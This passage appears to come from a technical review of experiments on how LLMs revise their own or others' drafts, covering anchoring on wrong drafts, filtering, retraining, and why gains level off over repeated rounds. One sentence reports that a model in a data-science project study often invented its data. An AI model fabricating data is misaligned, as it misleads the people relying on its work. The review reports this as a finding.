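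In programming, nearly all the harm came from wrong drafts. GPT-5-mini solved 70.6% of the 521 problems with a wrong draft when it saw that draft, and 77.4% when it saw the placeholder. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures on 754 such problems were 69.9% and 80.6%. Seeing a wrong draft thus lowered the solve rate by about 7 to 11 points, somewhat more than the average drops of 3.1 and 7.9 points. Right drafts made almost no difference, because both models solved over 96% of those problems either way.

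On the multiple-choice tests, the effects of right and wrong drafts cancelled out. Across both tests and both revisers, wrong drafts led to a net loss of 17 right answers out of 1,002, which could be due to chance, and right drafts led to a gain of 17 out of 296.

Wrong programs also did more harm on harder problems. GPT-5-mini's content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. Hard problems had more wrong drafts, but that explains only part of the difference. Assuming only wrong drafts did harm, each one lowered the chance of success by about 2 points on easy problems and 8 on hard ones.

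Ning and colleagues suggest that a draft program constrains the reviser more than a multiple-choice answer does. The program already sets out how to read the input, which functions to write and how they fit together, and the reviser works within that structure. In one of their examples, the reviser kept the draft's fragile input parsing when a rewrite would have been safer. Their explanation is close to the copying explanation, but the experiment measured accuracy, not how much of the draft the reviser kept.

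### Why an empty program helped so much

The scaffold effect in programming is much larger than the content effect and harder to explain. Gemini 3 Flash solved 43.1% of the problems when asked to solve them and 86.0% when asked to correct a program that did nothing.

Ning and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the placeholder, which gives the model a program to complete. The usual placeholder included the required function name if there was one, but a more neutral version without the name did almost as well (86.4% for GPT-5-mini and 85.1% for Gemini 3 Flash). No condition kept the review instruction but left out the placeholder, so the gain may have come from the instruction to look carefully for errors, which could have led these models to reason for longer.

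The programs written without a draft may also have failed for superficial reasons. GPT-4o-mini solved only 28.2% of the problems alone. When the models swapped roles, it still raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash's programs from 43.7% to 51.6%, so many of Gemini's failed programs were probably close to working.

The drafts' content made the results worse, but the scaffold effect was large enough to hide this. Deleting the draft and asking the question afresh lowered accuracy by 23 points for GPT-5-mini and 35 for Gemini 3 Flash, so someone who ran only that test could easily conclude that the drafts had helped.

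### When the draft is better than the reviser

When the roles were swapped, so that weaker models received drafts from stronger ones, the content effect was positive in all six comparisons and significant in five. GPT-4o-mini gained 26.8 points on GPQA and 25.1 on LiveCodeBench from the content of Gemini 3 Flash's drafts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 14.6 points on GPQA and 3.2 on LiveCodeBench from the content of GPT-5-mini's drafts.

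A weak reviser can still make a strong draft worse. On GPQA, 89.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's drafts were right, but only 57.6% of the answers were right after GPT-4o-mini revised them. At least 64 of the 178 right answers became wrong. The revised score was still higher than the 34.3% GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

This result is also evidence that a draft's influence on the revision is limited. GPT-4o-mini was shown the right answer nine times out of ten but often gave a different one. The instruction to identify errors probably made it more likely to switch, as similar instructions did in the experiments on intrinsic self-correction.

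### Rewriting or filtering a wrong draft

A system can keep the draft but try to clean it before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the incorrect drafts from their main experiments.

In the first method, the model rewrites the draft to fix any mistakes, then solves the problem with the rewritten draft in its context. In the second, called filtering, the model starts by writing a general strategy from the problem alone, without any calculation or final answer. It then reads the draft and keeps only the steps that are correct and fit the strategy. Finally, it solves the problem with just those steps in its context.

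The final prompts in both methods omitted the instruction to check the draft, which had done much of the damage to GPT-OSS-20B's scores. The fair comparison is therefore with an uncleaned draft and no checking instruction, as in the "wrong draft" column here (all scores in percent):

| Model and test | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 52.5 | 53.1 |
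| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 66.9 | 74.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 43.8 | 46.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

Rewriting helped less on GPQA, probably because the model has to read the incorrect draft to rewrite it. If reading the draft biases the model towards the same mistakes, they survive into the cleaned version. Filtering gives some protection against this because the model chooses a strategy before it sees the draft.

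Cheng and colleagues tested six models on eight sets of problems, for 48 comparisons. The models did better with the filtered draft than with the uncleaned draft in all 48, but better than with no draft in only 19. Discarding a draft that is known to be wrong and solving the problem afresh usually works about as well as filtering the draft, and takes one call to the model instead of three.

There were exceptions. Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% on HMMT 2025 with filtered drafts and 80.4% with none, and GPT-OSS-120B gained almost 14 points on AIME 2024 from rewritten drafts. Some wrong drafts evidently contain useful steps. But the extra calls also gave the models more chances to work on the problem, so a fair test would give the fresh attempt the same amount of computation.

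### Moving the draft to another place

A simpler change is to move the draft without altering it. Cheng and colleagues put the problem at the start of the prompt and the draft in the middle, where models tend to use information less. With the checking instruction still in place, GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA rose from 35.7% to 42.5%. Its score on CRUXEval, a test of reading code, fell from 81.0% to 55.5%, so the change isn't a reliable remedy.

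The draft can also go into a new conversation, so that the model reviews it as a document rather than as its own earlier turn. This should make the model more critical, given the evidence that models judge text more leniently in their own turn, but the draft is still in the context. In the main experiments of *Contextual Drag*, the drafts were already part of a fresh prompt. On AIME 2024, some of the drafts that Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B read came from the same models, and both still did much worse than with no draft. Even if a new conversation removes the effect of apparent authorship, it can't be expected to stop the draft's text from influencing the model.

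### Training a model to start again

Telling GPT-OSS-20B that a draft was wrong had not stopped it from following the draft's reasoning, so Cheng and colleagues trained it to start again. They built 80,000 examples, half with right drafts and half with wrong ones. Each example began with the model correctly judging the draft. If the draft was wrong, the example continued with a line about thinking through the problem again, followed by a solution GPT-OSS-20B had written without seeing any draft. If the draft was right, the model reused the draft's answer.

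These are the model's scores, in percent, before and after this training. The "no draft" column gives the untrained model's score.

| Test | No draft | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before | Right draft, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
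| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

(For HMMT 2025, the table of training results gives a starting score of 21.2% with a wrong draft, while the main results give 20.5%.)

The largest gain, 23 points on AIME 2024, comes from only ten problems. On the other three tests, the trained model gained at most about 7 points and remained far below its score without a draft.

It also lost 22 to 28 points when the draft was right. On AIME 2024, the gain and the loss are about the same size, so training helps overall only if at least half the drafts are wrong. The share would have to be about 80% on HMMT 2025 and about 93% on AIME 2025.

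The loss is odd, because the examples taught the model to reuse right answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model may have become too quick to discard drafts or spent too much effort on checking. The training could also have made it worse at mathematics in general. Testing the trained model without a draft would help separate these explanations.

When the trained model correctly judged an AIME 2024 draft to be wrong, it then solved the problem 52.9% of the time, up from 28.5% before training and about the same as without a draft. This rate rose from 16.4% to 30.5% on HMMT 2024 but fell from 43.3% to 38.7% on AIME 2025.

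Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, which rewarded only correct final answers, improved scores by just 2 to 5 points when the draft was wrong. Such a reward does not specifically teach the model to abandon a line of reasoning.

### Replacing earlier attempts with a summary

If old drafts were mainly a burden, models should do better with a short summary of them. Yen and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same task, model, feedback, grader and number of attempts. One run kept every earlier attempt in the context, and the other replaced them with a summary. These are the changes in the success rate:

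| Test | Pairs of runs | Change with a summary, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 800 | +1.8 |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 800 | +0.5 |
| AdvancedIF (complicated instructions) | 200 | −0.5 |
| CLBench DKR (specialist knowledge) | 180 | −6.1 |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 180 | −7.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 360 | −14.4 |

Summaries made little difference on the tests of programming and complicated instructions, but lowered success on the other three tests. On HealthBench, the runs with summaries had 52 fewer successes in 360 pairs.

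This is probably because these answers have many parts, and most of a failed answer may be good. A model that sees only a summary has to write the good parts again and may leave something out. AdvancedIF answers also have to meet many requirements, but the feedback on them could include a verdict on each requirement, which indicated what to keep. A program is easier to rebuild from the problem and the failed tests.

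The experiment tests anchoring imperfectly, because a summary can still describe the old approach and the model may follow it without seeing the original wording. Still, if copying the exact words of old attempts had been the main obstacle, summaries should have clearly helped somewhere, but the largest gain was 1.8 points.

### When to revise and when to restart

Whether revision beats a fresh attempt depends on how good the drafts are and what the reviser does with them. Let a be the share of drafts that are right. Let k be the reviser's accuracy after seeing a right draft, r its accuracy after seeing a wrong one, and s its accuracy with no draft. Revision is better when

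a · k + (1 − a) · r > s

If k is larger than r, this is the same as

a > (s − r) / (k − r)

For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, before the special training and with the instruction to check the draft, k was 73.1%, r was 17.5% and s was 51.9%. Revision pays only if more than 62% of the drafts are right:

(51.9 − 17.5) / (73.1 − 17.5) ≈ 0.62

The thresholds on the other three tests are between 47% and 68%. GPT-OSS-20B's own accuracy is below the threshold on all four tests, so revising drafts as accurate as its own should lower its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that the model's accuracy did decline when it repeatedly revised its own work, while a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate as they added more answers. The calculation is rough because it treats all problems alike, even though correct drafts come mostly from easier problems.

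After the special training, k was 50.6% and r was 40.6%. Both are below 51.9%, the untrained model's score on AIME 2024 without a draft, so the trained model would score lower than that with any mix of drafts.

Once outside feedback, such as a test, has shown that a draft is wrong, a is zero and the choice depends only on r and s. Revising is then better if the model repairs wrong drafts more often than it solves the same problems from scratch. The comparison has to use problems the model has just failed, because a fresh attempt at those will succeed less often than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

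The size of r depends on the feedback and the model. In Yen and colleagues' experiments, being told only that an attempt had failed helped Sonnet 4.6 a good deal with programming but hardly helped DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen3 Coder Flash. On the specialist questions in CLBench DKR, five attempts with only that feedback scored 1 point higher than five independent attempts, on average across six models. With critiques informed by the grading criteria, Opus 4.7 solved 50% of those questions, while no model solved more than about 14% in five independent attempts.

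Revision with good feedback can also cost less than independent attempts, even though each prompt is longer. Across four coding models on HumanEval Pro, a set of runs cost $0.94 on average when models had up to four attempts and saw details of failed tests, and $1.02 when they had up to five independent attempts. Runs stopped at the first success, which came sooner with feedback. The cost comparison on DKR leaves out the critic, so revision looks cheaper than it would be in practice.

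Restarting puts every part of an answer at risk, which matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose an answer must meet 18 requirements, and a fresh attempt has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one. It meets all of them less than 2% of the time (0.8¹⁸). If a draft already meets 14, and the reviser has a 74% chance of repairing each of the other four and a 99% chance of keeping each of the 14, the revision meets all 18 about 26% of the time (0.74⁴ × 0.99¹⁴). Restarting loses much less on a mathematics problem with a single answer, because if the draft's approach is wrong, most of what follows from it is wrong too.

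## Why gains level off over repeated rounds

Many systems put a draft through several rounds of critique and revision, and each round usually improves it less than the one before. These gains would level off even if the draft had no influence on the revision, so the leveling off alone is not evidence of anchoring.

Suppose a model has failed 100 tasks. In every round it has a 60% chance of fixing each of 60 of them and a 3% chance of fixing each of the other 40, and these chances never change:

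| Round | Tasks fixed | Tasks still failing | Share of remaining tasks fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37 | 63 | 37% |
| 2 | 16 | 47 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| 4 | 3 | 37 | 8% |

The model fixes a smaller share of the remaining tasks each round, even though its ability stays the same and no task gets harder, because the easy tasks are solved first and mostly hard ones remain. Independent attempts with the same chance of success on each task would produce the same numbers. The plateaus in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* could also have arisen this way.

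Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted an exponential curve to the falling gains from repeated debugging:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and λ is the rate of decay, so effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. They report that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Where the curve fitted well on HumanEval, λ ranged from 0.34 for Codestral to 1.33 for GPT-3.5-turbo. In the example above, the number of tasks fixed falls at a rate of about 0.8 per round, and the share of remaining tasks that get fixed falls at about 0.5. Both rates are within that range, so decay at this speed doesn't show that a model gets worse at debugging over repeated attempts.

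### Other reasons for a plateau

The first round of feedback often contains most of the new information. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran several coding tools with three low-cost models for up to ten repairs, and found that the first three or four repairs brought most of the gain. They tested one tool in two versions, one that showed the model the tests before it wrote any code and one that revealed test results only as feedback. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by an average of 4.6% when the model had seen the tests beforehand and by 871% when it had not. By the third repair, the increases had fallen to 0.3% and 2.8%, because earlier feedback had already shown what the tests required.

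Different models also tended to level off at similar scores when they used the same tool. On a code translation task, Qwen3.5-27B started near 30% and Gemma 4 near 85%, yet both leveled off at roughly the same score. That would be surprising if each model's anchoring on its own drafts determined where its score leveled off. Kiecker and colleagues didn't repeat every run, though, so small differences between the curves mean little.

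Gains also level off because models run out of easy errors to fix. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly, but logic errors remained difficult. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while the models without long reasoning levelled off early.

A model can also stop finding faults in its work before the work is good. In *RefineBench*, unguided models stopped refining within the five turns even though most of their responses still failed. In *Pride and Prejudice*, growing self-bias led models to give poor translations nearly perfect scores.

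New errors can cancel out repairs. If a is the share of answers that are right, h the harm rate and r the recovery rate, the share right after another round is

a′ = a · (1 − h) + (1 − a) · r

This stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it repairs, which happens at

a* = r / (r + h)

In Zhang's GSM8K counts, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers. If these rates held in every round, its accuracy would rise from 17% to 43%, 55%, 60% and 63%, and level off at about 65%. Accuracy would then stay flat because each round would make about 12% of all answers wrong and correct another 12%.

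Self-Refine's curves from 2023 probably mix several of these causes. These are the average scores that Madaan and colleagues report for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making programs faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing a sentence with many given words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

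Gains level off abruptly only in the first task. Sentiment reversal improved slightly more in the second round than in the first. When the models invented acronyms, one quality could improve while another declined, so Madaan and colleagues had the models score each quality separately and used the scores to select an output.

### Twelve rounds of the same request

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran the loop for much longer, up to 12 turns. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and hard mathematics. After the first turn, the model received only its previous output and a short request, such as to refine it or make it more novel. The history therefore never built up, but later prompts also left out the original task.

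They turned each output into a vector that represents its meaning, V(t), and measured how far it moved in each turn:

change(t) = 1 − V(t−1) · V(t) / (‖V(t−1)‖ ‖V(t)‖)

On this measure, 0 means that the two outputs have the same meaning. When asked to refine an idea, Llama changed it by 0.114 on turn 2 and by only 0.006 on turn 12. Claude's changes fell from 0.182 to 0.068. When asked for more novelty, however, Claude still changed its ideas by 0.207 on the last turn. Llama evidently needed only one previous version in its context to settle into near-copies, though the experiment has no baseline in which the model solves the task again from scratch.

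The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this. The main text gives the general request as "This idea can be better. Improve it." The exact prompts in the appendix instead include a statement that the idea "is good" before the request for an improvement. A model told that the idea is good may be less likely to make large changes.

One of Claude's ideas shows how a score can level off while the text keeps changing. It began as a swarm of small sensors that follow ocean currents. By turn 3 it involved quantum-entangled organisms, and by turn 12 it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A grading model gave it 9 out of 10 for originality on every turn from turn 3 on, and 1 out of 10 for feasibility.

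In programming, Claude and GPT-OSS-20B did best on the first turn, and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. When asked for faster code, Claude passed 90% of the tests at first. The models could no longer see the task, so they may have dropped something the tests needed, such as a required name. Under some of the vaguer requests, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

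Mathematics seemed to show the opposite pattern. Llama's average accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5%, and reached 82% when it was asked to elaborate on each step. Yet by then only about 1% of the short phrases in its answers were new, and text that hardly changes should rarely go from wrong to right. An accuracy of 82% would also be remarkable for such a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty. A Gemini model graded all twelve answers together, so grading errors may explain part of the late rise.

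Javaji and colleagues list "stagnation" and "flawed anchoring" among the common failures, but give no counts for either. In one mathematics problem, Claude had to link every pair of numbers from 1 to n whose sum is a perfect square, and find the smallest n that joins all the numbers in a single network. It reached the right answer, 14, on turn 3 and kept it until turn 6. On turn 7 it switched to 15, which it repeated for the remaining five turns. Those repeats could be anchoring on the previous output, but the switch itself was a move away from a correct draft.

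### Whole projects revised twice

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) tested newer models on a much larger task. A writer model found a dataset, analysed it with scripts and wrote a short paper. A program ran the scripts, and a grader model scored the project on 26 criteria. The writer then had two chances to revise, each with up to 40 tool calls (steps such as running a command or reading a file) and 30 minutes. It started each revision in a new session with its files, the record of the run and the grader's comments.

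Seven models served as both writers and graders, and each of the 49 writer-grader pairs did three runs. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, with a gain of about 13 points from the first revision and 5 from the second. The writers changed 837 files in the first revision and 658 in the second, a drop of only about a fifth, so the second revision gained less per changed file.

In 35 of the 294 revisions (12%), the writer changed no files. Alexander doesn't say why, or how many of these writers had exhausted their budgets. Among revisions of projects that already ran, 99 of 214 sessions ended without the writer choosing to finish, so some of the 35 may have run out of tool calls or time before making an edit. Others may have had nothing to fix, since Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a perfect score to 51% of the projects it graded, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41% of its projects. Anchoring therefore stopped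 writers from changing anything in at most 12% of revisions, and possibly far fewer.

Revision also broke 26 projects that had run before, and in 24 of those cases the writer had run out of tool calls or time. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 99% and received a single comment, on the discussion section. Its rewrite corrupted two formatting commands, the model used up its remaining tool calls trying to repair them, and the score fell to 89%.

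Alexander also had the writers revise without feedback, and gave them the whole budget in one session with no revision. These are the average scores, in percent, from the six models other than the writer:

| Writer | First version | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions with feedback | One long session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
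| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had little room to improve. DeepSeek had used all 60 tool calls in 18 of its 21 first sessions, so much of its early gain probably came from finishing interrupted work, which it could do only once. Haiku often invented its data, and it improved mainly when a grader pointed this out.

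The grades are too noisy to show when an individual run has levelled off. When the same grader marked the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the score changes in the last round were smaller than the grader's own variation.

### Repeated refinement against majority voting

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers. Its accuracy, averaged over 16 chains of refinement, gradually declined instead of leveling off, while majority voting improved.

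The balance between harm and recovery predicts such a decline. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 73.1% after reading right drafts and 17.5% after reading wrong ones. If those rates held in every round, its accuracy would fall from 51.9% to 46%, then 43%, and eventually to about 39%. The calculation is rough, partly because other models had written those drafts. It does show that anchoring could lower the plateau, by making recovery from wrong drafts less likely, without causing the curve to flatten.

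Unlike refinement, voting pools independent attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. A vote over many independent attempts will almost always choose the right answer. Refinement carries errors from one round to the next and ends with a single answer, so its attempts aren't independent and it doesn't pool them. Voting over the final answers of several refinement chains, with the same total number of model calls, would separate the effect of independence from the effect of pooling.

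Gains from voting also level off. Extra votes stop helping once the most common answer to each problem is clear, and they make the result worse on problems where that answer is wrong.

The usual alternative to repairing a program is to write several independent versions and test each one. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) found that in one configuration, repair with up to 22 samples had only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent programs. Feedback from a stronger model made repair better than independent attempts at every budget they tested. When a human programmer's explanations replaced GPT-4's own, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Both gains came from better critiques, even though the model was still working from the failed program.

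### When a plateau does point to anchoring

If old drafts are limiting a model's improvement, its results should start improving again when someone removes the drafts but keeps the critique. In the worked example, 37 tasks are still failing after four rounds. If the drafts made no difference, a fresh attempt with the same critique would fix about two of them. Fixing ten or more would be good evidence that the drafts had been limiting improvement.

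A test of how earlier drafts affect revision has to keep the critique in the context, because removing it also removes information about the error. Adnan and Kuhn's "fresh start" clears the whole conversation and returns to the original problem, so it can't separate the effect of the drafts from that of the feedback.

Repeated edits in the same place are a more direct sign of anchoring than a flat curve. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that models repairing code on their own made most of their successful repairs within two passes, then returned to the same locations and made similar changes. GPT-5.3 Codex solved the most problems in those two passes, while Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 had the most unsolved after five. The paper argues that the remaining problems weren't harder and that the models' own reasoning had become the obstacle. However, a model might also repeat its edits because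 it couldn't find the fault.

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), models wrote programs to control robots and tried again after a failure. Models that edited the failed program changed less of it than those that wrote a new one, and they recovered from fewer failures (21.4% in the main evaluation). But the editing models were given a different instruction as well as the old code, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

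The closest test is *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026), which compares repair using only a critique with repair using the full history of earlier refinements. It tests GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of Python and Java programming problems, starting from several first programs for each task and allowing ten repair attempts. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed.

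Whether a failed program was fixed depended mostly on the task. It was 36 times more likely to be fixed if another first program for the same task had passed than if every first program had failed. This gap between easier and harder tasks is wider than in the worked example, where ten rounds would fix nearly all of the 60 easier tasks and about a quarter of the 40 harder ones.

Adding the full history didn't improve recovery overall, and it lowered recovery by 7.5 points on APPS-Comp, one of the harder sets. Among the programs that never recovered, about 49% stayed the same for all ten attempts with the full history, compared with about 38% with the critique alone. This difference is consistent with anchoring, although the two groups of unrecovered programs aren't identical. Accumulated history can't explain the 38%, because those runs didn't include it.

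On APPS-Comp, gains level off when the prompt includes the history of failed programs and resume when that history is removed, but a longer prompt might have hurt the models even without failed programs in it. Padding the critique-only prompt with unrelated text to match the length of the prompt with the history would test this. The most informative cases would be programs that keep failing after revision on tasks where another first attempt passed, since the model can evidently solve those tasks.
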